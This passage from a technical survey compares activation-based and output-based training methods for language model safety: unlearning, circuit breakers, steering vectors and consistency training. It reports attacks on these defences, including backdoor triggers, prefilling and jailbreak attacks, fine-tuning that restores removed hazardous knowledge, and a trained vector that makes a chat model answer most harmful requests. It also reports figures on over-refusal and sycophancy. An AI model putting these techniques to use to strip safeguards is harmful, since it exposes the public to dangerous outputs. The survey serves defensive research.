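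Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four evenly spaced layers, which typically worked better than disturbing one. They disturbed only the prompt positions, because the adversary and the model were training on different answers. On Llama 3 8B, refusal training alone reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 13.5%. Adding LAT and a similar disturbance of the input vectors reduced it to 6.8%, but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. Because both disturbances were added together, we can't tell from this comparison how much LAT contributed.

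The backdoor experiments isolate the effect of LAT better. Each of five models had learned to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, and Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove this behaviour without using the phrase. One of these models had an average reward-model score of −12.9 when the phrase was present. DPO raised the score only to −8.7, while DPO with LAT raised it to 2.7, slightly above the 2.2 the model originally scored without the phrase. LAT greatly improved the results for the other models too.

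### Robustness and over-refusal in later tests

Zou and colleagues' most impressive result for circuit breakers was that an attack on Llama 3 succeeded only 9.6% of the time, even when the attacker could feed the model arbitrary input vectors instead of real tokens. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and achieved a 100% success rate. Ordinary users can't supply such vectors, and Zou and colleagues had called the threat unrealistically strong. But the 9.6% figure came from a weak version of the attack, so it was poor evidence that the harmful states were unreachable.

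Yousefpour and colleagues compared several losses on Llama 3 8B. The output-level method was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which resembles DPO with only the rejected answer. The table gives percentages. Prompt-only attacks need no access to the model, and the other attacks use its gradients, its input vectors or a prefilled answer. Of the last three columns, the first two show how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful, from two collections, and the third shows its average score on general tests.

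| | Prompt-only attacks | Attacks with access | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 92.0 | 85.1 | 67.1 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 26.5 | 43.2 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
| RMU | 7.9 | 15.6 | 72.4 | 76.9 | 54.8 |
| Circuit breakers, public model | 6.6 | 10.2 | 52.4 | 85.8 | 66.5 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 2.9 | 18.0 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| Representation bending | 3.0 | 3.3 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 65.9 |

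The original model averaged 34.0% over the eight attacks. NPO gave the best protection against attacks through the prompt and the worst against attacks with access. Yousefpour and colleagues attribute this to NPO training only the outputs. That fits the pattern, though the retrained circuit breakers weren't much better than NPO against attacks with access. Representation bending's own developers ran the comparison, and the method's 3.3% depends on how strong their attacks were. Schwinn's result is a reason to treat that number with caution.

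The two circuit-breaker models show that over-refusal depends on the training data as well as the loss. The public model, whose training data included XSTest, answered XSTest prompts about as often as the original model but answered only 52.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Yousefpour and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on data drawn partly from WildJailbreak, and their model answered 89.2% of the same harmless prompts. A developer who tests for over-refusal on prompts like those in the harmless training set will therefore underestimate it.

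Activation-level training can cause less over-refusal than teaching refusals directly. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Llama 3 8B wrongly refused 39.5% of test requests after refusal training, 28.5% after LAT and 16.5% with circuit breakers. The gap was smaller for Mistral, which wrongly refused 33.0% after refusal training and 27.0% with circuit breakers.

Someone with a copy of the weights can also retrain the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models in this way, including five Llama 3 8B variants with special defences such as circuit breakers and LAT. For each of nine kinds of tampering, the software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. A grader rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer.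 Under the worst attack, every model scored above 0.74.

The search over settings matters because a defence can look strong against an untuned attack. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers could confirm resistance to several hundred at most. Keeping the weights private prevents most fine-tuning attacks, but not those made through a company's own fine-tuning service.

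### How much removed knowledge comes back

A model that has lost some knowledge should need to learn it again from scratch. If a little fine-tuning restores far more knowledge than the fine-tuning data contains, the knowledge was still in the weights. This test applies equally to output-level and activation-level unlearning.

The simplest output-level method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the text to forget. With the terms that *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) describes, its loss is

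$$L_{\text{GA}} = -\beta\, H_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, H_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy on each kind of text. The first term can fall forever as the forgotten text becomes less likely, so training can wreck the model. NPO avoids this by weighting the correction for each text by $2\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d$ is the change in the text's log-probability since the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls from 1 to 0.013 once the log-probability has dropped by 50.

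Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to train Llama 3 8B to forget dangerous biology, then attacked each resulting model in 11 ways. The original model scored 0.78 for conversation and 0.70 on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores 0.25. The table shows four of the methods. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with an added term for retained text. "Share regained" is the fraction of the lost score that the best tampering attack restored.

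| Method | Loss on text to forget | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering | Share regained | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Outputs | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.13 |
| Rerouting | Activations | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% | 0.76 |
| RMU | Activations | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | Activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.71 |

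Prompts recovered little of the knowledge from any of these models, but tampering recovered most of it, and fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art methods within 16 steps. The activation-level losses were clearly better than gradient difference at preserving conversational ability, since gradient difference left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Only one of the eight methods, which simulates tampering during training, kept the score after attack below 0.5, and its model was as poor at conversation as the gradient difference model.

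Sheshadri and colleagues had found a similar ranking with a much smaller attack, retraining each model up to 20 times on the same two examples. The original Zephyr 7B scored 62.5% on the biology questions. Gradient ascent reduced this to 37.4%, and retraining brought it back to 63.0%. The RMU model reached only 50.3% after retraining. Adding LAT reduced the average share regained from 74.7% to 59.9% across both methods and both subjects. In Che and colleagues' results, however, the RMU model regained more with LAT than without it.

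Output-level methods also did badly in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026), which scored dangerous knowledge on a different scale. The original model scored 5.21. NPO cut this to 0.98, but relearning raised it to 5.01, reversing 95% of the drop. Gradient ascent cut the score to 1.53, and relearning raised it to 4.88, reversing 91% of the drop.

However, *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) found the opposite order. It removed a tenth of a dataset from each model, fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the removed part, and measured how easily a short prompt brought back the rest. NPO ended with the least recoverable text of any method, and recovery rose more sharply for RMU when training used AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimiser. With an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, every method resisted recovery better, and the NPO model stayed close to one that had never seen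 the removed text. This result, from an output-level loss, is the best evidence of real removal among these experiments.

So the optimiser, the dataset and the strength of the attack seem to matter at least as much as where the loss applies. Removing part of a known dataset may also be easier than removing biology knowledge that a model picked up from thousands of sources in pretraining.

Both kinds of loss appear mainly to suppress that kind of knowledge, since two repeated examples can't teach the answers to a thousand varied biology questions. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) also found that after RMU on Llama 3.2 3B, some of the knowledge returned even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions that didn't contain it. An extra training stage after RMU reduced the recovery but slightly lowered general ability.

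*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces RMU's weakness to the directions in which it moves the activations. Its gradient on forget text is proportional to $h(t) - c\,u$, which lies largely along the directions in which activations vary most. Changes there are easy to reverse. A likely reason is that corrections to a weight matrix scale with the activations entering it, so fine-tuning acts fastest along directions where these are large. The proposed remedy projects $h(t)$ onto the directions of small variation before computing the loss:

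$$\sum_t \|P_{\perp} h(t) - c\,u\|^2.$$

This still leaves the question of where in the network to apply it.

### How much layer and position matter

The safety methods differ in which layers they target. RMU can work with a loss at a single layer, circuit breakers use two layers in the first two thirds of the network, and representation bending works best in the last third. Zou and colleagues confirmed that the choice of layer controls where the change begins. When they fed their Llama model a harmful opening, its activations turned sharply away from the original model's at layer 10 and later layers, but not at layer 5. This happened while the model was still reading the opening, so a loss on the tokens of harmful answers can act before the model writes anything of its own, which helps to explain the resistance to prefilling.

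A more systematic test comes from mathematics, and its results concern capability, not safety. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, added an activation term called Hidden-Align to DAPO, a variant of GRPO. For each problem, the model writes ten solutions. The term takes the last-layer activation of every correct solution at the token just before the model starts to write its final answer, and pulls these vectors together:

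$$L = L_{\text{DAPO}} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\cos(h_i, h_j)\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.001.$$

$P$ is the set of all pairs of correct solutions. Their average cosine similarity at this token was already about 0.84, so the term started at only 0.00016. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks still rose from 52.0% to 58.2% for Qwen3-4B, and by 3.8 points for a smaller model and 5.4 points for a larger one.

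Wang and colleagues then changed one choice at a time in the 4-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, and averaged its accuracy over four competition benchmarks.

| Activation term | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.7 |
| Hidden-Align: pull correct solutions together at the last layer, just before the answer | 49.7 |
| Push all solutions apart | 45.3 |
| Push wrong solutions apart | 44.4 |
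| Pull all solutions together | 42.6 |
| Push correct and wrong solutions apart | 41.2 |
| Hidden-Align at layer 32 | 44.2 |
| Hidden-Align at layer 16 | 43.9 |
| Hidden-Align within the answer | 43.0 |
| Hidden-Align at the end of the response | 41.0 |
| Hidden-Align with five times the weight | 40.4 |

Moving the loss by four layers or a few tokens removed most of the gain, and a fivefold increase in its weight lowered performance instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the token before the answer works because the solutions have mostly converged by that point, but their activations still partly reflect the different routes they took. Within the answer, the activations are already so similar that the loss has little to correct.

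Wang and colleagues conclude that only pulling correct solutions together helps consistently. But pushing all solutions apart, which moves the correct ones in the opposite direction, also raised the average by 3.5 points. Differences of that size may therefore reflect chance or the effect of adding any such term. The competition benchmarks have only 30 to 45 questions each, and Wang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run. Hidden-Align's lead of more than four points over every other single change is harder to dismiss, but the result needs to be replicated with other models and subjects.

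They also applied the same loss to the logits, which are computed one matrix multiplication later. Average accuracy was 42.6%, less than a percentage point higher than when they trained without this loss term.

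## Output losses that train edits to activations

Hidden-Align defines its loss on activations and trains ordinary weights. Representation fine-tuning and trained steering vectors do the reverse. They freeze the weights and train a small edit to the activations, using a loss on the model's output probabilities. This loss leaves the same things undetermined as it does in ordinary fine-tuning, but these methods restrict the changes that training can make. People often group them with circuit breakers and RMU because all of these methods work on the residual stream, though circuit breakers and RMU define their losses on activations.

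### Representation fine-tuning

*ReFT* builds on a test from interpretability research. To find out whether a few directions in the residual stream carry some concept, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies the readings along those directions from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. LoReFT, the main method in the paper, computes the new readings with a trained formula instead of copying them from a second prompt:

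$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

If the stream is 4,096 numbers wide and the rank is 4, $R$ has four rows, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. $Rh$ gives the current readings along these four directions, and $Wh + b$ gives the readings that should replace them. The bracket is the difference between the two, and $R^{\top}$ maps that difference back to the stream's 4,096 dimensions, where it is added to $h$. Afterwards, the four readings equal $Wh + b$, and the part of the stream at right angles to the four directions is unchanged.

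Two simpler edits are special cases. If $W$ equals $R$, the formula reduces to $h + R^{\top}b$, which adds the same steering vector to every input. If $W$ and $b$ are zero, the formula removes the part of $h$ along the four directions. In the two-number example, with the single direction $R$ = (0.71, 0.71), this removal turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). LoReFT can learn either of these edits, or one that varies with the prompt.

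$R$ and $W$ have 16,384 entries each and $b$ has 4, so each edited layer adds 32,772 trainable parameters. LoRA at rank 4 adds 32,768 for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so one LoReFT edit is about the same size as one LoRA edit. LoReFT trains fewer parameters overall because it makes fewer edits. In the LLaMA-7B experiments, its trainable parameters equalled 0.031% of the model's parameter count, compared with 0.826% for LoRA.

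| | LoReFT | LoRA | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable numbers (width 4,096, rank 4) | 32,772 per edited layer | 32,768 per square matrix | 4,096 per edited layer |
| Where it acts | Residual stream, after a layer | Output of a weight matrix inside a layer | Residual stream, after a layer |
| Token positions | A few at the start and end of the prompt | All | Usually all |
| Varies with the input | Yes | Yes | No |
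| Can merge into the weights | No | Yes | Yes, as a bias |

LoReFT edits activations at prompt positions, but its loss covers only the answer tokens. These edits therefore influence most of the answer indirectly, through later layers' attention to those positions.

This may explain where LoReFT did well. On eight sets of commonsense questions with very short answers, it raised LLaMA-7B to an average of 80.2%, compared with 74.7% for LoRA. On arithmetic problems that need written working, it reached 42.6%, compared with 46.9% for LoRA. *ReFT* suggests that the edit's effect weakens as the answer gets longer. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because LoReFT also did well at following open-ended instructions. A judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for LoRA and 80.9% for full fine-tuning.

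### Steering vectors from averages and from preferences

Researchers found the earliest steering vectors by gradient descent, with a separate run for each sentence they wanted the model to produce. That is impractical for large models, and later methods needed no loss. Contrastive activation addition uses pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question but end in opposite answers. The vector is the average difference between the two prompts' activations at the answer letter. It is similar to the Δμ that steered better than probes in Sadeghi and Becker's tests.

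Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, found a weakness in this method. They took a question about whether to report a discovery of buried gold or quietly keep it, appended the letter for keeping the gold, added the wealth-seeking vector, and let Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. The model still recommended honesty. The activations at the letter evidently reflected which option the model had just read and had little to do with what it would write next.

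Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains the vector with a DPO loss. The reference model is the same model without the vector, and the vector $v$ is the only thing that can change:

$$L_{\text{BiPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_T \mid x;\, dv)}{\pi(y_T \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_O \mid x;\, dv)}{\pi(y_O \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y_T$ is an answer that shows the target behaviour, $y_O$ is one that shows the opposite, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x; dv)$ is the model with $dv$ added at one layer. At each step the software sets $d$ to 1 or −1 at random. When $d$ is −1, the software subtracts the vector and swaps the roles of the two answers, so that training also makes the reversed vector useful.

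The difference was largest for refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none of the harmful requests in the test, even with vectors computed from averages, but the trained vector made it answer 73%. An attack that adds an optimised suffix succeeded 16% of the time, and subtracting the same vector cut that to 0%. The wealth-seeking vector and three other persona vectors changed the model's MMLU score by at most half a percentage point. The vectors also worked in two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2, one of them on Chinese text.

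### AxBench

Power-seeking and refusal are broad behaviours, and Cao and colleagues compared their vectors only with other vectors. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a wider comparison, using 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Many of the concepts were narrow, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method was given 144 examples to learn from, then tested on whether it could bring the concept into answers to unrelated instructions.

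A language model gave every answer three grades from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one low grade lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and grades of 0, 2 and 2 give 0.

The table averages scores over the two layers of each model. The last three rows come from a follow-up, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which used the same concepts and scoring method.

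| Method | Loss | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | None | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Cross-entropy on text | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | Cross-entropy on text | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | Cross-entropy on text | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction that detects and steers | Cross-entropy on text, with a sparsity penalty | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | None | 0.24 | 0.24 |
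| Sparse autoencoder feature | Reconstruction of activations | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Probe direction | Classification of activations | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Trained steering vector | Cross-entropy on text | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| *Follow-up:* steering vector | BiPO | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| *Follow-up:* steering vector | Cross-entropy on text | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| *Follow-up:* steering vector | RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Prompting was clearly the best method on the larger model. The probes detected the same concepts as well as any method, with an average AUC of 0.94, but were nearly useless for steering. The same mismatch between the probe's direction and the output's direction appears here on a much larger set of concepts.

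The two steering vectors in the table that were trained with cross-entropy have the same form and essentially the same loss, but one scores at most 0.04 and the other at least 0.62. The follow-up varied the vector's strength at random during training and searched much harder for good settings. Those changes made far more difference than replacing cross-entropy with a preference loss, which added about 0.07 on each model.

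Sparse autoencoder features also did better when labelled examples were used to select and label them. With this method, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) came close to LoRA's score on AxBench. An automatic pipeline had labelled the original features, so some of the failure came from choosing the wrong feature.

### A preference loss for unusual behaviour

RePS, short for reference-free preference steering, is the preference loss from the follow-up. Its developers suspected that BiPO scored badly because its loss compares everything with the unsteered model. An answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is extremely improbable under that model, so a loss that discourages departures from it works against the goal. With the vector added, RePS computes

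$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|}\log \pi(y^c \mid x;\, v) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x;\, v),$$

where $y^c$ is an answer with the concept, $y$ is an ordinary answer, and the vertical bars denote length in tokens. The weight $\beta^{+}$ is the amount by which the unsteered model's log-probability for $y$ exceeds that for $y^c$, or 1 if that is larger. If the ordinary answer has a log-probability of −60 and the answer with the concept has −100, the weight is 40. The original model thus still sets the strength of the push, but the loss no longer rewards staying near it.

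A second term, $\Delta^{-}$, reverses the preference and removes any positive part of the activations along $v$ instead of adding the vector. The loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$, therefore trains the same direction both to introduce the concept and to suppress it.

On Gemma 3 27B, the RePS vector scored 1.27, compared with 1.23 for cross-entropy and 1.55 for prompting. LoReFT, which had outscored the vectors on smaller models, fell to 0.44 with RePS and 0.13 with cross-entropy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a longer search over settings might have improved its scores. BiPO can work on large models despite its low scores in this comparison. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used it to train vectors for relationship-seeking behaviour in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and middle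 layers worked best. A chat model can already write warmly, so that target is much closer to its usual text than mentioning a bridge in a programming answer.

Vectors had a clear advantage over prompts when a user tried to undo the control. Wu and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B not to do something and then had the user ask it to ignore that instruction. On the same 0-to-2 scale, suppression scored 0.73 with the RePS vector and at most 0.28 with a system prompt. Without an attack, prompting scored higher, at 1.26 compared with 1.03. The attack used text to contradict the prompt, and a vector contains no text to contradict. The experiment did not test an attacker who can change the activations.

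### Side effects and transfer to new prompts

AxBench checks only whether a steered answer is relevant and fluent. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models and also measured effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage on average. The strongest, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), is trained to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. On the 9B model, it raised the concept grade by 1.30 but lowered scores on measures scaled to a common range by an average of 0.12.

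The breadth of the target behaviour also matters. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), activation steering could match or beat prompting on the most general version of a behaviour but fell well behind on more specific versions. RePS beat untrained vectors but still trailed prompting overall. The difference between general and specific behaviours helps reconcile AxBench's results with Cao and colleagues' good results on broad personas.

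With little data, steering can beat fine-tuning. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthful answers, and steering did substantially better than LoRA at every training set size tested. The LoRA-tuned model also lost more general ability as the number of examples grew. The training sets were small, like those people use to build steering vectors, so the result doesn't show which method is better with thousands of examples.

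A vector that works on average may fail on many individual prompts. Azizi and colleagues cite earlier work in which difference-in-means vectors moved behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. They traced many of these failures to the directions in which the behavioural loss curves most sharply. The part of a typical vector along these directions made up 1% to 5% of its squared length, and steering with that part alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. Subtracting that part barely changed the vector but improved the generated text in all 25 comparisons. This correction needs no training, and no method in the AxBench table used it.

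Yang and colleagues tested a bigger change of prompt by training each method on English examples and applying it to instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives the 2B model's results on the 0-to-2 grades. The last column is the share of the overall gain in English that remained in the other languages.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Gain retained |
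|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 79% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 57% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

The concept carried over almost completely, but the steered model became worse at answering the question, which a test of the target behaviour alone would have missed. LoRA and LoReFT kept more of their gain, possibly because, unlike a fixed vector, they can adjust to a prompt on which the edit does harm.

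### Text losses combined with activation penalties

Some objectives combine a loss on outputs with a loss on activations. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) copies the last layer's activations three times and trains a separate edit for each of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The loss is the cross-entropy of each copy's target text plus a penalty on the squared distances between the edited activations. At each token, the method then combines the three probability distributions into one. Llama-2-7B scored 56.5% on average with this method and 55.1% with an alternative method.

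The edit is less flexible than it looks. It passes a deviation from the shared activations through two low-rank matrices, but that deviation is always the same trained bias $b_i$. As written, the formula therefore gives

$$\Delta h_i = b_i A_i B_i + b_i,$$

which doesn't contain $h$ at all. Each edit is a steering vector. Since it acts just before the unembedding, it adds a fixed number to the logit of each token, whatever the prompt. The activation penalty only keeps the three vectors close together. It can't preserve or remove anything the model represents about a particular request.

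### An adapter over sparse features

What a trained steering vector has learned is hard to tell because its 4,096 numbers have no labels. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a preference loss to train an adapter that adjusts labelled features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2. The autoencoder describes activations using thousands of features, such as "dashes" or "legal terminology". At each token, the adapter takes the residual stream as input and selects which features to strengthen or weaken. The autoencoder's decoder then converts these adjustments into a change to the stream. The rest of the model stays frozen.

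For each preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the adapter minimised the SimPO loss, from which RePS also descends:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

This loss resembles DPO without a reference model. Dividing by length stops long answers from counting more, and $\gamma$ sets the margin by which the preferred answer should win. Training also penalized the adapter for changing many features. On the 2B model, the adapter changed an average of 95 features per token and cut the loss from 6.99 to 2.58, not far from the 2.19 of full fine-tuning. The best fixed steering vector built from averages reached only 5.39, so one vector for all prompts couldn't capture much of the preference data.

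Ferrao and colleagues then had a language model sort the features into groups by their descriptions. The "style" group covered punctuation, formatting and length, and the "alignment" group covered topics such as honesty, flattery, violence and refusal. They switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured how much the loss rose.

| | Style features | Alignment features |
|---|---|---|
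| 2B: number in the group | 15,391 | 11,143 |
| 2B: loss without them (2.58 with all) | 5.12 | 2.63 |
| 9B: number in the group | 1,889 | 2,920 |
| 9B: loss without them (2.46 with all) | 3.21 | 2.67 |

Per feature, removing the style features raised the loss about 37 times as much as removing the alignment features in the 2B model, and 5 to 6 times as much in the 9B model. Sorting errors don't explain the difference, since the ratios would still be about 22 and 3 even if every misclassified feature had no effect.

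The adapter clearly relied on style to lower its loss, but this doesn't show that preference data teaches style instead of values. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that couldn't change the style features, the 9B adapter lowered the loss from 6.09 (with no adapter) to 2.62, which was 96% of the original adapter's improvement. For the 2B model, the share was 70%. The larger model's original adapter evidently used style because it was available, even though the loss could be lowered nearly as far without it.

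The adapters also learned the preferences poorly. The 9B model's win rate on a test of open-ended answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and blocking the style features raised it only to 5.6%. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero, whereas a 9B model fully fine-tuned by the developers of SimPO scored 77.8% on the same test. Some of the style changes may therefore result from this particular adapter exploiting the loss, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data would not necessarily produce them.

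The dataset's rankings came from a reward model, so any preference for formatting may come from that model rather than from people. A drop in the activity of "alignment" features isn't necessarily bad, since the group includes features for violence and deception as well as honesty. The experiment is strong evidence that changes in presentation can greatly reduce a preference loss. It is still unclear whether a normally trained chat model gets most of its improvement that way.

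### Edits that exist only during training

Every edit so far stays in place when people use the model. Preventive steering and concept ablation fine-tuning instead apply an edit during training and then remove it. Both use an ordinary text loss and aim to let the model learn a task without picking up an unwanted trait from the same examples.

Preventive steering comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) classes it with other vectors built this way. The researchers prompt a language model with a description of the trait to write system prompts that encourage or discourage it. They then average the target model's activations over its answers to each kind of prompt and subtract one average from the other. They did this in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama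 3.1 8B for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts.

The method adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. The two-number example shows why this can work. Suppose the model starts at h = (0, 0), so the behaviour y is 0, and the training answers are flattering enough to call for y = 2. Ordinary training changes the weights so that they add (1, 1) to h, and y is then 2 for every user. If the software adds (1, 1) itself, the loss is already zero and the weights don't change, so y returns to 0 when the software stops adding the vector. The result depends on the vector's strength. If the software adds only (0.5, 0.5), the weights learn to supply the rest, and y is 1 after the vector is removed. If it adds (1.5, 1.5), the weights learn to subtract the excess (0.5, 0.5), and y is −1 after the vector is removed.

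Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data that elicited the traits directly and on data with narrower faults, such as wrong answers in mathematics or medicine. The shift in activations along a persona vector correlated with how strongly the model's answers showed the trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. Preventive steering limited the rise in the traits, and it preserved MMLU scores better than subtracting the vector after training did.

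Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, removes the unwanted direction instead of supplying it. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). If $e$ is a direction of length 1, every training pass replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (e \cdot h)\,e.$$

Backpropagation applies the same projection to the error, so $\delta$ becomes $\delta - (e \cdot \delta)\,e$. The weights before the ablation then receive no correction that would make them write along $e$. The next matrix to read the stream also doesn't learn to use $e$, because its gradient is computed from inputs that lack that direction. Adding a vector, by contrast, passes the whole error back and changes only its size.

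To choose the directions, the researchers looked for the main ways fine-tuning changed the activations, or sparse autoencoder features involved in the change, and read the texts that activated each one most strongly. They ablated those that seemed unrelated to the intended task. This required no examples of the bad behaviour. The main test was emergent misalignment in models trained to write insecure code. CAFT reduced misaligned answers to general questions by a factor of about ten without making the models worse at the coding task. It also helped on multiple-choice tasks in which an irrelevant cue always agreed with the right answer during training.

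A badly chosen direction affects the two methods differently. Suppose the researcher picks (1, 0) when the behaviour depends on (1, 1). If the first number is ablated, training can still raise the second to 2, and the model ends up with the full behaviour. Adding (1, 0) supplies half of the behaviour needed to fit the data, so the weights learn only the other half. Adding (2, 0) would supply all of it, but using the wrong direction requires a larger vector, which in a real network disturbs more of what the model needs to learn the task.

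## Tokens against activations in controlled comparisons

Preventive steering and CAFT depend on a researcher picking the right direction in the activations. Consistency training instead uses the model's own behaviour on a clean prompt as the target, and trains the model to keep that behaviour when the prompt also contains a misleading cue. BCT applies the target to the answer's tokens, and ACT applies it to the activations. The two methods can share prompts, starting model and trainable weights, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of where the loss applies.

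### BCT and ACT step by step

Suppose the clean prompt is a multiple-choice question about 2 + 2, and the wrapped prompt begins with a sentence claiming that experts usually choose a particular option, which is wrong. In BCT, the initial model answers the clean prompt. Developers then fine-tune it with ordinary cross-entropy, for one pass through the data, to write the same answer after the wrapped prompt.

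ACT needs no written answer. It runs the initial model on the clean prompt and the model in training on the wrapped prompt, and penalises the average squared distance between their residual streams:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T}\big\|h_{l,t}(\text{wrapped}) - h^0_{l,t}(\text{clean})\big\|^2.$$

$N$ is the number of layers, $h^0$ is the initial model's fixed activation, and $T$ is the longest suffix of tokens that both prompts share. In the example, $T$ covers the whole question. Its tokens are the same in both prompts, but their activations differ because attention has brought in information from the cue.

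Irpan and colleagues first applied the loss at all token positions, which made training diverge. Restricting it to the prompts' shared ending fixed this. However, if a jailbreak adds text after the request, the prompts may share only a few closing tokens, and the loss then excludes the request itself. The model can also still attend to the cue while it writes its answer, since the cue lies outside $T$.

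A test without training had suggested that matching activations would help. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on a wrapped prompt and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompt, at every layer and every prompt position. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the patch and 65% with a patch at layer 20 alone. The patched model could still be sycophantic because the patching stopped when the answer began.

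Patching simulates a matching loss of zero over the entire prompt. After ACT training, the same model avoided sycophancy 64% of the time, so ACT achieved about two fifths of the improvement produced by patching. Training more layers helped a little, as the figure was 60% when only the second half of the network could change.

### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues trained five models and searched for a learning rate separately for each method. For the jailbreak data, they kept only harmful requests that a model refused when asked directly but answered when the request was wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The table gives percentages, with attack success averaged over two test sets.

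| | Sycophancy avoided: untrained | BCT | ACT | Attack success: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 46.8 | 9.5 | 19.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 57.9 | 10.5 | 19.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 27.0 | 57.8 |
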